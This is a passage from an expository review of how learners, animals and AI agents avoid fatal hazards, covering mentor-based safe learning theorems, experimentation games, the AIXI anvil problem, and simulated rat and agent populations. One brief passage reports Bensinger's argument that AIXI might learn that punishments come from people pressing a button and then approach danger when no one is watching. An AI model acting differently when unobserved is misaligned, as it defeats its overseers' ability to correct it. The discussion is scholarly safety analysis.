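How the learner measures distance matters a lot. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a sensible measure would have to place the two spots far apart.

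The other assumption is that the mentor follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Rules of the form "eat every berry below a certain size" are such a family if the berries come in a good spread of sizes, because each answer narrows the range of possible cutoffs. If an adversary chose every berry, it could keep picking sizes close to the cutoff, so the theorem then requires a stricter limit on the family.

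The learner gives a weight to each candidate rule and proceeds as follows.

1. At random moments it asks the mentor, then lowers the weight of every rule that predicted a different action.
2. In other rounds it picks a rule at random, favouring those with more weight, and notes which action the rule recommends.
3. It looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor took that action. If it finds one, it goes ahead. Otherwise it asks.

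The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the search for a similar case limits the loss from each one. Together they make both the total regret and the rate of asking approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows.

The guarantee is much stronger when a situation is described by few measurements. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million rounds (T = 10^6) and one measurement (n = 1), this gives a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. With ten measurements, the regret is 0.52 and the learner asks about 720,000 questions. Reducing that regret to 0.01 would take 10^42 rounds.

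### Rewards as well as survival

A learner could survive and still achieve very little. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and three co-authors extended the result to a learner that must also earn rewards in a world with traps. The mentor and the learner start in the same place and follow separate paths, and regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's. In Heaven or Hell, a learner that ends up in hell while the mentor goes to heaven has almost the largest possible regret, even though it can still be asymptotically optimal.

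They prove that the regret and the number of questions both grow no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of measurements, so the average of each per round goes to zero as T grows. Ignoring the constants, a learner with one measurement would need about 32,000 questions in a million rounds, and a learner with ten measurements would ask in about half of those rounds.

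Because the learner never sees its payoffs, the survival theorem holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The proof applies the theorem to payoffs that measure how far the learner's next state is likely to differ from the mentor's. This shows that the learner reaches much the same states as the mentor would, and that its total loss is at most T + 1 times its regret in the survival problem.

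The paper describes the learner as starting without prior knowledge, meaning knowledge of the environment. The learner does start with a perfect measure of similarity and a family of rules that includes the mentor's. The paper acknowledges that reliably recognizing unfamiliar situations is still a major open problem. It leaves out what people learn from near misses, such as the extra care someone takes with food after a serious poisoning.

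### Learners that can surpass the mentor

Plaut's learners try to match the mentor, but Vanessa Kosoy's agent in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* can outperform its mentor. The mentor must avoid traps and have some chance of taking the best action, but it can choose poor actions most of the time. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the agent takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor take it there. It can then pick the best of the actions the mentor has shown to be safe.

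This works because Kosoy assumes finitely many possible worlds, each with finitely many states, so the agent can eventually see a demonstration everywhere it needs one. A forager who never meets exactly the same situation twice would have to keep asking.

Cohen and colleagues' own agent, Mentee, does not need situations to repeat. It keeps probabilities for every computable environment and for the rules the mentor might be following. The more it expects to learn by letting the mentor act, the more likely it is to do so. When it doesn't defer, it takes the action it estimates to be best. Because Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, it cannot keep expecting to learn a lot forever, so its chance of deferring goes to zero. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

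Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 squares. Some squares gave a reward of 1 with probability 3/4, and others were traps that gave −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than both the mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on only about 6.7% of its steps.

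The theorem's guarantee is weaker than this result might suggest, because it compares Mentee with what the mentor would achieve from Mentee's current position. A Mentee already in a trap therefore still counts as matching the mentor. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe. When Mentee acts on its own judgment, it may generalize badly and destroy itself.

### An agent that respects precedent

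Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter tried to close this gap with a pessimistic agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). The agent keeps only its most probable hypotheses about the world, just enough for their total probability to reach a set level, β. It then judges each plan by the worst result that any of these hypotheses predicts. The agent usually defers to the mentor if it expects the mentor to do better than its own best plan would in that worst case.

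Suppose the agent thinks a red berry is nourishing with probability 60%, useless with probability 30% and deadly with probability 10%. If β is 0.8, it considers only the first two possibilities and sees no danger. If β is 0.95, it considers all three and won't eat the berry. A mentor can correct false alarms as well as give warnings. If the agent sees the mentor eat several red berries and thrive, the deadly hypothesis becomes so improbable that the agent can start eating them. A lone agent that plans for the worst may never learn that something it avoids is safe, as with the infra-Bayesian agent that avoided a harmless arm for its whole run.

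Cohen summarizes the main safety result in a post under the name michaelcohen (2020). For any event up to a chosen level of computational complexity, the designers can set β high enough that the agent will almost certainly never cause the event unless the mentor has already caused it. The event could be "everyone is probably about to be dead". The designers don't have to define it, but they do need an upper limit on its complexity.

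Nobody could run this agent on a realistic problem, because the calculations would be far too large. Cohen also questions how useful the agent would be if β were high enough for anyone to trust it. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah notes that such an agent might defer to the mentor forever. This resembles the choice in Plaut's negative theorem.

### Where the mentor's knowledge comes from

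All these learners rely on someone who already knows what is safe. In the Mentee experiment, the researchers gave the mentor the locations of the traps. A human mentor may have learned from a chain of earlier mentors, but the first of them must have seen another person die, survived a milder form of the hazard, calculated the danger or inherited a fear that evolved through earlier deaths. Otherwise the advice began as a guess, which may have been wrong.

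A mentor who learned alone by trial and error has the same gaps in knowledge as any other survivor. In the forest where bad berries kill only half the time, the mentor could honestly recommend a deadly kind. The theorems don't protect a learner from this, because they guarantee only that it will do about as well as its mentor. If the mentor has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, so does a learner that matches the mentor perfectly.

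Good mentors can also make trial and error safer. Cohen and colleagues point out that parents try to make a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child might break an arm but not its neck. The child can then learn a lot from its own mistakes before it has to judge which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to investigate.

### Who goes first?

If no mentor is available, people can still watch what happens to others. But someone has to take the risk, and everyone would prefer it to be someone else. Keller and Rady analysed this problem mathematically in *Breakdowns* (2015). Their example is the lithium-ion battery, which is lighter than the older nickel–cadmium type. After lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires in a series of incidents on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium for its A350.

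In their model, several players each choose between a safe machine with a known cost and a risky machine that may be cheaper. The risky machines are either all good or all bad, and everyone sees who uses a risky machine and when one breaks down. In the simplest version, only bad machines break down, so a single breakdown shows that all the risky machines are bad, and everyone switches permanently to the safe machine.

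If the players are optimistic enough, they all use the risky machine until something goes wrong. If they are more pessimistic, each would rather let the others test it. Suppose a person who tests a new berry loses 30 points on average, and the result is worth 10 points to each of ten people, including the taster. The group gains 70 points overall, but the taster ends up 20 points worse off, so nobody volunteers.

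However, Keller and Rady show that players in a group will try the risky machine even when a lone player with the same beliefs would be too pessimistic to try it. Each day without a breakdown makes everyone more optimistic, so a player who starts can get others to join and then learn from their results. In some of the equilibria Keller and Rady construct, players who leave the costliest experiments to someone else end up worse off than the player who does them.

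A breakdown in this model costs the player money, and the player then switches to the safe machine. If a breakdown killed the player instead, only the others could benefit from the news. A player deciding whether to try the risky machine would then have less to gain and more to lose, and so a stronger reason to wait.

Information about failures is also less useful when nobody knows who has been taking the risk. *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2016) studies players who hear about every breakdown but cannot see which machine the others are using. Suppose a type of berry has a 50% chance of being bad, and a bad type has a 10% chance each day of making a regular eater ill. After ten days without illness, the chance that it is bad falls to about 26% if one person has been eating it, but stays at 50% if nobody has.

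Bonatti and Hörner found that each player waits for a random length of time and then switches to the risky machine. If players knew exactly when someone else would start, they would either start immediately or wait long enough to learn from that person. Because they start at different times, they come to hold different beliefs. An early starter knows that the risky machine has been tested at least once, while someone still waiting can't tell whether nothing has gone wrong because the machine is safe or because nobody has tried it.

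The players do better when they can see each other's choices, because starting early can then encourage the others. Bonatti and Hörner connect this with a US government system for tracking medical devices, which records how much doctors use each device as well as what happens to patients. The newcomer in the berry forest, who heard only from survivors, needed a similar record of what people ate and what happened to them.

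### Groups that stop too soon

A group may never discover which option is best, even with a complete record of everyone's choices and results. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) considers people who arrive one after another and each make a few choices between two uncertain options. Each person can see the record so far and tries to do as well as possible for themselves.

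Suppose foragers know a blue berry that relieves hunger half the time. They also find a red berry, which they know nothing about but which works 80% of the time. Each forager eats two berries. The first forager starts with a red one, because if it works they can eat another. If it fails, which happens one time in five, its estimated success rate drops to one in three by Laplace's rule.

The next forager can expect one success from two blue berries. Trying a red one first gives 1/3 of a success on average. If it works, the estimated success rate for red only rises back to 1/2, so the second berry adds 1/2 on average either way. The total is about 0.83, so the forager eats blue berries. Everyone who arrives later has the same evidence and makes the same choice, so the group never tries the better berry again.

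Banihashem and colleagues prove that such failures have a positive probability for any fixed number of choices per person, whether people care about their total reward, their best result or their worst one. Someone who can't tolerate a single mistake, such as a person relying on an autopilot, cares about the worst result. Since the losses continue with every new arrival, the group's regret grows in proportion to time.

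This kind of learning corrects misplaced trust better than misplaced fear. If a group wrongly trusts a dangerous food, people continue to eat it, and the resulting illnesses and deaths eventually reveal the mistake. If the group wrongly fears a harmless food, people produce no new evidence because they avoid it. A group of self-interested people can therefore acquire the same permanent, mistaken caution as a lone agent with a dogmatic prior.

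### Learning from patients who died

Nobody has to volunteer to try potentially fatal actions if enough deaths have already happened for other reasons. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi and co-authors (2021) used the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They looked for "dead-ends", conditions from which a patient will die whatever doctors do next.

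Their program scored a death as −1 and everything else as 0. For each treatment, it estimated the best score that later care could achieve. A score close to −1 meant that the patient would almost certainly die even with the best care. They proposed that the more likely a treatment is to lead to a dead-end, the less often doctors should choose it. If the chance is 80%, for example, doctors should choose it at most 20% of the time. They found evidence of dead-ends in the records, and differences between the treatments that their method classified as secure and those that patients had received.

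The program could learn about fatal treatments without giving one to anybody. But doctors often give drastic treatments to patients who are already dying, which can make a treatment look deadly when the illness caused the deaths. The program can correct for this only as far as the records show how ill each patient was.

### Could it happen to me?

A death warns only those who think the same thing could happen to them. Birds safely eat many berries that poison people, so a forager who copies birds may die. A berry that kills a bird may also do people little harm. The learner has to decide which differences between itself and others matter, and cannot safely find out by tasting the berry.

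Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, cannot make this connection at all. AIXI treats the world as a program that receives its actions and sends back its perceptions, and does not model its own reasoning as part of that world. It might therefore drop an anvil on the computer it runs on, expecting its perceptions to continue afterwards, a failure known as the anvil problem.

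People see others die or suffer brain damage and conclude that the same could happen to them. Bensinger thinks AIXI can't do this because it considers only computable worlds and is not itself computable. A limited version called AIXItl is computable, but it is longer and slower than any program it considers. Two identical copies could therefore never fully understand each other, or draw direct conclusions about themselves from each other's computations.

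A commenter called cromulented went further and argued that AIXI would not learn about death even from its twin's destruction. The destruction doesn't interrupt AIXI's own perceptions, so it is just one more observation.

I think an agent can learn what would destroy it by watching similar machines, but how much it learns depends on the probabilities it starts with. Suppose it considers three possibilities: anvils destroy every machine like it, they destroy every such machine except itself, or they destroy none. It gives these probabilities of 20%, 5% and 75%. If it then sees an anvil destroy another machine like it, it can rule out the last possibility, and it is now 80% sure that an anvil would destroy it too. If it had started with 1%, 24% and 75%, it would be only 4% sure. Seeing more machines destroyed would not make this second agent any surer, because anvils destroy all the other machines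 under both remaining possibilities.

The disagreement is therefore about AIXI's prior, which favours worlds that a short program can describe. Another commenter, matheist, imagined several AIXItls in a room with cameras and mirrors, each able to read the others' perceptions and rewards. The shortest program that explained all this data might describe every machine in the room in the same way, including the one doing the reasoning. If an anvil then fell on one of them and its readings turned to garbage, the others would have a reason to avoid anvils.

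Bensinger expects the prior to favour survival, because a program that must stop after some special event is longer than one that keeps going. The commenter Cyan replied that a program in which anvils crush every computer except AIXI's needs an extra rule for the exception, which makes it longer too. Another commenter, itaibn0, objected that every program AIXI gives much weight to must already single out AIXI's computer, because AIXI's perceptions come from there. Nobody in the discussion calculated which program would be shorter, so the question remains open.

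Bensinger's claim that AIXI cannot represent its own death is probably too strong. Cole Wyeth points out in the comments that AIXI considers programs that stop producing output. Martin, Everitt and Hutter used these programs to define AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying. Wyeth has discussed the anvil problem with Hutter and reports that Hutter doesn't expect it to matter in practice, because an agent with a camera can watch itself act and build a model of its own hardware.

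Trainers could also punish AIXI whenever it went near something dangerous. Bensinger replies that it would learn what its trainers consider dangerous and miss any hazard they overlooked. It might also learn that the punishments come from people pressing a button, and go to the edge of a cliff when nobody was there to press it.

Bensinger had argued that a better design is possible because people don't drop anvils on their own heads. Cyan replied that Cyan's children would long ago have been maimed or killed by exactly that kind of mistake without their parents' precautions and constant watching. Bensinger agreed and said the key question was whether AIXI would ever grow up.

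## Simulated populations that face deadly choices

An agent can learn to avoid a hazard by asking or watching others. A population can also come to avoid one without any of its members learning about it, because those that approach it leave fewer offspring. Researchers study how this kind of selection combines with learning in simulated populations, where they can let any number of agents die.

### Avoidance that nobody learned

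Suppose a berry kills one in ten of the animals that eat it, always before they breed. One animal in a hundred is born with a dislike of the berry, and its offspring inherit the dislike. The animals are otherwise alike. All the avoiders live to breed, but only nine-tenths of the eaters do, so the ratio of avoiders to eaters grows by a factor of 10/9 in every generation. After 88 generations, 99 animals in a hundred dislike the berry. If it killed half of those that ate it, this would take only 14 generations.

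The shares of eaters and avoiders change by the same arithmetic as Bayesian learning, even though no avoider has ever tasted the berry and no eater has learned that it kills. To find the next generation's shares, we multiply each type's share by its survival rate and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. A Bayesian agent does this with its hypotheses, multiplying the probability of each by how well it predicted the evidence. But an eater that updated its beliefs like Martin and colleagues' agent would become more confident that the berry was safe with every meal it survived, even as eaters became rarer.

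Selection can only spread a dislike that some animal already has, and survival matters to it only through its effect on the number of offspring. If the berry killed only animals that had finished breeding, the share of avoiders would not change. If the berry killed a tenth of eaters before they bred but nourished the survivors enough to have 20% more young, eaters would still take over the population, because they would average 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times as many young as avoiders.

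The process also takes many generations, so the hazard has to stay the same for a long time. Lindström, Selbing and Olsson (2016), in *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments*, cite experiments in which fruit flies evolved an inborn avoidance of something harmful in fewer than 40 generations. They expect such tendencies to evolve for recurring threats, especially if the first encounter can be fatal.

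### When copying pays

An animal that meets a new kind of berry has no inherited dislike to protect it, but it may be able to copy older animals. Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, summarize their earlier models of when copying is worthwhile. Natural selection favours animals that stick to what they copied if learning for oneself is costly or error-prone, and if the environment changes, but not too much. Inborn tendencies are enough if the environment never changes, and other animals' habits are already out of date if it changes very fast. Biologists call the idea that costly individual learning favours copying the *costly-information hypothesis*.

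One of Boyd and Richerson's models makes the argument exact. Individual learners have a chance δ of acquiring a useful skill by themselves. Copiers first look at n members of the previous generation, and copy the skill if any of them has it. Otherwise they try to learn it by themselves. With probability γ, the environment has changed and the old skill is useless. Copying spreads through a population of individual learners if

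(1 − (1 − δ)^n) × (1 − γ) × [D(1 − δ) + C_I − C_S] > K,

where D is the value of the skill, C_I and C_S are the costs of acquiring it individually and socially, and K is the cost of having the ability to copy at all. The first two factors give the chance of finding a skilled animal whose skill still works, and the square bracket gives the benefit of copying it.

Suppose δ is 0.5, n is 3, γ is 0.1, D is 10, C_I is 4 and C_S is 1. The left side is then 0.875 × 0.9 × 8, or 6.3, so copying spreads if the ability lowers fitness by less than that. We can count a risk of death as part of C_I. If a lone learner also has a one-in-two chance of dying, and would otherwise have a fitness of 20, the risk lowers its fitness by 10 on average. C_I rises to 14 and the left side to about 14.2, so copying would spread even if the ability lowered fitness by 14.

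All this assumes that the animals worth copying are still doing well. *Model 18*, a tutorial on simulating social learning, gives the example of eating the same mushrooms as your neighbour, which is safer than testing mushrooms yourself "assuming your neighbour isn't sick or dead".

### Rogers' paradox

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that copying can spread because it benefits the individuals who copy, without making their population do better than one that doesn't copy. In one of his illustrations, a rat that tries new foods sometimes eats poison, while a rat that copies an elder is safer but misses foods the elder never tried.

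Rogers' model describes an imaginary species, the snerdwump, in a world with two possible states. Each state has one right behaviour, which raises a snerdwump's fitness from 1 to 2, and one wrong behaviour, which lowers it to 0. In his numerical example, something disturbs the world in 80% of generations, and after a disturbance both states are equally likely. Individual learners always find the right behaviour, but learning reduces their fitness by 0.9, to 1.1. Copiers avoid this reduction by adopting the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation.

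The first copier almost certainly copies an individual learner, whose information is one generation old. In 20% of cases there has been no disturbance, and the information is still right. In the rest it is no better than a guess, so the copier's average fitness is 1.2. As copying becomes more common, copiers more often copy other copiers, so their information is older.

| Share of copiers | Fitness of individual learners | Fitness of copiers | Population average |
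|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.158 | 1.114 |
| 56% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 1.1 | 1.048 | 1.058 |
| Everyone | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Copiers increase for as long as they do better than individual learners, so their share settles at about 56%. Average fitness is then 1.1, the same as before anyone copied, a result known as *Rogers' paradox*. Average fitness would be slightly higher if only a quarter of the population copied, but copiers would still do better than individual learners at that point, so copying keeps spreading until the benefit is gone.

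In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) found the same result in a simulation where what agents learn affects whether they survive. An agent with the right behaviour has a 93% chance of surviving each step, and any other agent has an 85% chance. The population's average score for having the right behaviour settles at 0.58 when agents can only learn individually, and at the same level when they can also copy one another without penalty, or copy an AI system that learns from the whole population.

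Researchers have proposed several ways out of the paradox, including a "critical" learner that switches between copying and individual learning depending on which it expects to work better. This strategy works less well against fatal hazards, because a copier cannot switch if the first sign that a copied habit is out of date is its own death.

But fatal hazards also weaken the paradox itself. In Rogers' model, individual learners can find out everything that matters by giving up some fitness, so copying only spares agents that loss. When hazards are fatal, agents that see others die gain information they could not have gained through individual learning.

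### A hundred agents and ten options

Lindström, Selbing and Olsson built a simulation in which agents can gain this kind of information. At every step, each of 100 agents picks one of ten options. Each option gives a reward between 0 and 20, and up to seven of them also kill half of the agents that pick them. A deadly option can have a high reward, so agents can't tell from the rewards which options are deadly. The rewards stay fixed in some runs and change occasionally in others.

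Every agent keeps an estimate of each option's value, starting at 10. After each choice, it moves that option's estimate 30% of the way towards the reward, so a reward of 20 raises an estimate of 10 to 13. Agents strongly prefer options with higher estimates. If one option's estimate is five points lower than another's, they pick it about 1/148 as often.

Agents can also inherit three things:

- Preparedness, which consists of ten numbers, one for each option, that an agent adds to its estimates when it chooses. A negative number makes the agent less likely to pick the option.
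- The ability to learn by watching. At every step, the agent watches one other agent at random and updates its estimates as if the other's result were its own. If the other agent dies, the watcher counts this as a reward of −1000.
- The ability to learn from a parent, which gives the agent all of its parent's estimates at birth.

Seeing one death lowers a watcher's estimate of an option from 10 to −293. The watcher would then have to see about ten agents in a row survive the option and receive the maximum reward before it looked average again. If half of those who pick the option die, the chance of ten survivals in a row is about 1 in 1,000.

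After each step, the survivors reproduce until the population is back to 100, and those that have collected more reward are more likely to reproduce. Offspring inherit their parent's traits, with occasional random changes. At the start, all agents have no preparedness and are *asocial learners*, which learn only from their own rewards. The researchers ran the simulation for 50,000 steps, usually 100 times for each setting, and analysed the second half of each run.

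What an agent can know about deadly options depends on how it learns:

| Type of learner | Starts life with | Can learn that an option kills? |
|---|---|---|
| Asocial | No knowledge | No |
| Watches others | No knowledge | Yes, if it sees a death before picking the option itself |
| Inherits a parent's estimates | What the parent learned from its own rewards | No |
| Does both | What the parent learned from its own rewards and from others' deaths | Yes, and it may know from birth |

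An asocial learner that survives a deadly option with a high reward learns to value it. Its estimate of an option's value can fall because the reward is poor, but never because the option kills, so only inherited preparedness can make it avoid a deadly option that has a high reward.

Parents alone cannot solve this problem, because a parent that never watched others has learned only from choices it survived. It can pass on a preference for options that served it well, which protects its offspring as long as they keep choosing safe ones. But when the rewards change and the offspring look for something better, they have no warning about which options kill.

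An agent can learn which options are deadly by watching others die, but one that only watches starts life knowing nothing and may pick a deadly option before it has seen a death. An agent that also inherits its parent's estimates can start with warnings based on deaths that its parent or earlier ancestors saw. Such agents came to dominate when some options were deadly and the rewards changed. When the rewards stayed fixed and preparedness could not evolve, agents that only inherited their parents' estimates did about as well, probably because offspring had little reason to leave the options their parents had survived.

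### What preparedness costs

Preparedness evolved reliably even in populations that learned socially. It sharply reduced deaths from dangerous options, but agents also collected less reward, because an agent with an inherited preference for one option tends to stay with it after a better one appears. Asocial learners still gained from preparedness in most conditions, since living longer made up for the lost reward. The loss was greatest for agents that both watched others and learned from their parents, because they had a more flexible way of avoiding danger. Preparedness evolved even among them because it lowered their risk of death.

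The agents avoided danger more through inherited likes than through inherited dislikes. The strongest likes grew almost in proportion to the number of deadly options, while the strongest dislikes stayed about the same. When seven of ten options are deadly, an agent needs only one inherited number to favour a safe option, but seven to avoid every deadly one.

Dislikes also evolved when none of the options was deadly. Lindström and colleagues attribute this to chance, since a random dislike does little harm to an agent that can learn. An inborn aversion therefore does not prove that a species' ancestors faced a danger.

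### New dangers

In those runs the same options stayed deadly for all 50,000 steps. In another set of runs, only one option was deadly at a time, and at each step the danger had a 1 in 1,000 chance of moving to a different option. Agents that both watched others and learned from their parents dominated these runs whether or not preparedness could evolve, and preparedness contributed little. Because 2% of agents died of other causes at every step, an average life lasted at most 50 steps. A danger therefore lasted at least 20 lifetimes on average, which was long enough for parents' warnings to help their offspring but usually too short for new inborn tendencies to spread.

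The researchers could not study more than one moving danger because the populations collapsed. Selection and social learning both need survivors, and these populations died out before they could adapt.

Lindström and colleagues describe their model as a "best case scenario" for social learning. Parents pass on every estimate without error, agents lose nothing by watching others, and an agent that sees a death always knows which option caused it. Most importantly, the researchers supplied the score of −1000 for death, so the agents did not have to work out that death is bad, or that what killed another agent could kill them too.

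### Rats that learn what to eat but not what to avoid

Norway rats come to like a new food after smelling it on another rat's breath, if the smell comes with carbon disulphide, which rats' breath contains. Bennett Galef and colleagues reported in 1983 that rats come to like the food even when the other rat is sick from poison, rather than learning to avoid it.

This is puzzling because rats can recognize sickness. In a 1980 experiment, rats that drank a liquid while caged with a poisoned partner later avoided the liquid. Other species do learn aversions from one another. Red-winged blackbirds avoid an unpleasant food after seeing another bird react to it once, and day-old chicks have a similar ability.

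Noble, Todd and Tuci (2001), in *Explaining Social Learning of Food Preferences without Aversions*, investigated whether the deadliness of poisons could explain why rats learn food preferences from each other but not aversions. They simulated up to 500 rats, which lived in 25 nests and searched 50 sites for food. One food type in ten was toxic. Ten types were available at any time, and a new type replaced an old one every 16 days, so the rats kept meeting unfamiliar food.

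A rat that ate something toxic either died at once or returned to the nest sick and avoided that food from then on. Inherited traits determined how readily a rat tried new foods, whether it smelled its nest-mates' breath, how many of them it smelled, and whether it took their health into account. Rats that considered health learned to avoid new foods they smelled on sick rats, while those that didn't came to like any new food they smelled. Smelling breath and judging health each used a little energy, and rats misjudged a nest-mate's health 5% of the time.

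The researchers varied the chance that a toxic food would kill from 0 to 1 in 21 steps. They ran the simulation ten times at each level, for 25,000 simulated days or more than 80 generations. The rats evolved three different ways of feeding:

| Chance that toxic food kills | Tries new foods | Smells nest-mates' breath | Avoids foods smelled on sick rats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.3 | Almost always | No | No |
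| About 0.4 | Much less often | Yes | Yes |
| Above about 0.55 | Very rarely | Yes | No |

Real Norway rats behave like those in the last row. Deadlier poison left fewer sick rats to give a warning, which helps explain this result even though each warning should have been worth more. About 13 rats per 1,000 came back sick when toxic food never killed, compared with 3.3 at a lethality of 0.4 and none at a lethality of 1. The drop was partly due to the rats' caution. If they had eaten as much toxic food at a lethality of 0.4 as they did at zero, about 60% of the 13, or nearly eight, would have come back sick.

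Noble and colleagues tested this explanation by artificially adding sick rats, so that at least 3.3 in every 1,000 rats were always sick. Rats then kept the ability to learn from sick nest-mates even when toxic food was always fatal.

False alarms also mattered, though less. With 3.3 sick rats per 1,000 and a 5% error rate, a rat that judged the health of 1,000 nest-mates would identify about three sick ones and mistake about 50 healthy ones for sick. Each false alarm about a new food could make the rat reject something good. When the researchers prevented these mistakes, rats used health as a guide over a somewhat wider range of lethality.

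### Too deadly for its victims to teach

A hazard can be so deadly that its victims cannot teach others about it. Animals can connect a food with illness when its poison makes most of its victims ill, but they never see what happened if it quickly kills the victims far from the nest. What others can learn therefore depends on how visible the deaths are as well as on how deadly the poison is. Lindström and colleagues' agents learned a great deal from options that killed half the time, because any agent could see the deaths. Noble and colleagues' fatally poisoned rats disappeared, so the other rats could not learn from their deaths.

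Their nest-mates could still protect themselves by eating only what living rats had eaten. This strategy becomes more reliable as poisons become deadlier. At a lethality of 1, every rat that has eaten a toxic food is dead, so any food on a living rat's breath is safe. When toxic food kills only half of those that eat it, survivors can spread a liking for it, like the honest survivors in the berry forest. At a lethality of about 0.4, the simulated rats adapted to this risk by smelling around 11 nest-mates a day and learning from both sick and healthy ones. At higher levels, where they no longer took health into account, they smelled as few as two. The number rose again at the highest levels, where they had little chance of meeting a poisoned rat.

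This explanation of real rats' behaviour depends on poison killing quickly. Galef told Noble and colleagues that wild rats can take time to become sick and can then stay sick for a long time before dying. When they let fatally poisoned rats in the simulation return to the nest before dying, natural selection favoured learning from sick rats even at the highest lethality. They acknowledge that if this happens in the wild, their model can't explain why real rats ignore sickness. Commercial rat poisons do kill slowly, which lets other rats acquire a liking for the bait, but nobody knew whether natural toxins usually work this way.

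### Learning how much to copy

In these models agents inherit the ability to copy. In *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025) asked whether agents could instead learn from their own rewards how much to copy. Agents in their model weight each feature of an option, such as how many others choose it. If following the majority is rewarded, an agent gives more weight to others' choices and follows the majority more in future, even among unfamiliar options. Experiments with 1,941 people supported this account, although none of the choices was dangerous.

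They then simulated 100 agents with eight options, some of them fatal, for 1,000 steps. New agents with no knowledge replaced those that died. In more dangerous environments, agents gave more weight to others' choices and less to others' past success. Their reliance on others' payoffs or age did not clearly change.

No living agent in this simulation has experienced a fatal outcome, so none can have learned to copy by being hurt. Agents probably learn to copy because those on deadly options soon die, leaving most of the others on safe ones, so following the majority tends to work well. Agents that happen to copy less may also die sooner, which would raise the average weight among the living even if no individual changed. The average weights alone do not show how much each process contributed.

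How far information should travel depends on how harmful the hazards are. *Social learning moderates the tradeoffs between efficiency, stability, and equity* (Li, Rahimian and Fang, 2025) models 50 agents searching a square for patches of food. An agent that finds food attracts every agent within a certain distance. With ten patches, the group collected food fastest when this distance was about 0.15 times the length of the square's side. At shorter distances, agents missed one another's discoveries. At longer distances, too many went to the same patch and arrived after most of the food was gone.

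The researchers then added hazards. An agent that hit a hazard lost points and warned the others within range, which steered away. The best range grew with the penalty, because warnings prevented more harm. Warnings could help even when the penalty was zero, by keeping agents out of areas with no food. But every agent in this model survives to send its warning. If the hazards killed agents before they could signal, a longer range would add nothing, just as a larger nest would not have helped the simulated rats learn from companions that never came back.

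### Language models that could copy one another

Agents that have access to others' discoveries may not use them well. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) tested this in *From Solo to Social Learning* with large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Ten copies of a model each chose among 25 options for 100 rounds. In the social version, a copy could also look at another copy's latest choice and how much that choice had earned. Looking and choosing both used up a limited budget of tokens, the pieces of text that such models read and write.

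A simple learning algorithm with no language model earned more when it could observe others, so the information was useful. The three language models did not reliably benefit. Total reward rose by 1.5% for one and 4.0% for another, and fell by 20.7% for the third. All three earned less per token, by about 30% to 52%, but only the largest of these drops was statistically significant.

In 93% of the cases that the researchers could compare, the option that the third model copied was better than the best one it had found by itself. But once instances of this model could see good options, they stopped looking for better ones, as in Rogers' paradox. Instances of another model sometimes used up their tokens deciding whether and whom to observe, before they had chosen an option. Correcting both problems did not make social learners reliably better than solo ones.

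In another test, two larger models wrote instructions for themselves and could copy and revise one another's. Again, neither clearly outperformed solo learners that used the same number of tokens. Five copies of one model ended a run with instructions that came, on average, from a single early revision. When the copies worked alone, their instructions came from almost five separate revisions.

None of the options in these tests was fatal. Searching more narrowly meant missing some rewards, but if untried options could have killed, it would also have prevented deaths. The results therefore don't show whether language models would benefit from watching one another in a deadly environment.

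### What the populations are given

Noble and colleagues found in early trials that populations that started with random behaviour often died out when poisons were very lethal. They therefore started with rats that rarely tried new food, smelled one another's breath and already knew which of the first ten foods were safe. Their simulation can show how a cautious population stays cautious, but not how the first rats acquired that knowledge. Lindström and colleagues' agents began without such knowledge, but the survivors could replace all the dead after every step. A real species that breeds slowly might not recover from the same losses. In Schultner and colleagues' simulation, the population cannot die out because new agents appear even when none are left to reproduce.

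A simulation can show that a proposed cause is enough to produce a behaviour, but other causes might produce it too. Galef had also suggested that rats' wariness of new food and dislike of bitter tastes protect them so well that they would gain little by learning aversions from others. To decide between such explanations, researchers would need to know how lethal toxins were in the environment where rats evolved, which is very hard to measure. Noble and colleagues suggest comparing species instead. If their account is right, blackbirds and chicks should avoid more kinds of food than Norway rats do, and should learn from a larger share of their companions.

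## Experiments with animals and people

### Learning from an illness

Norway rats may not learn food aversions from one another, but a rat that survives a poisoning learns from it quickly. Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, tested whether rats associate illness and electric shock with different cues. Thirsty rats drank sweetened water, and every lick also set off a light and a noise. X-rays then made some rats ill, while others received shocks. The researchers later tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided sweet water but not bright, noisy water, and the shocked rats did the opposite.

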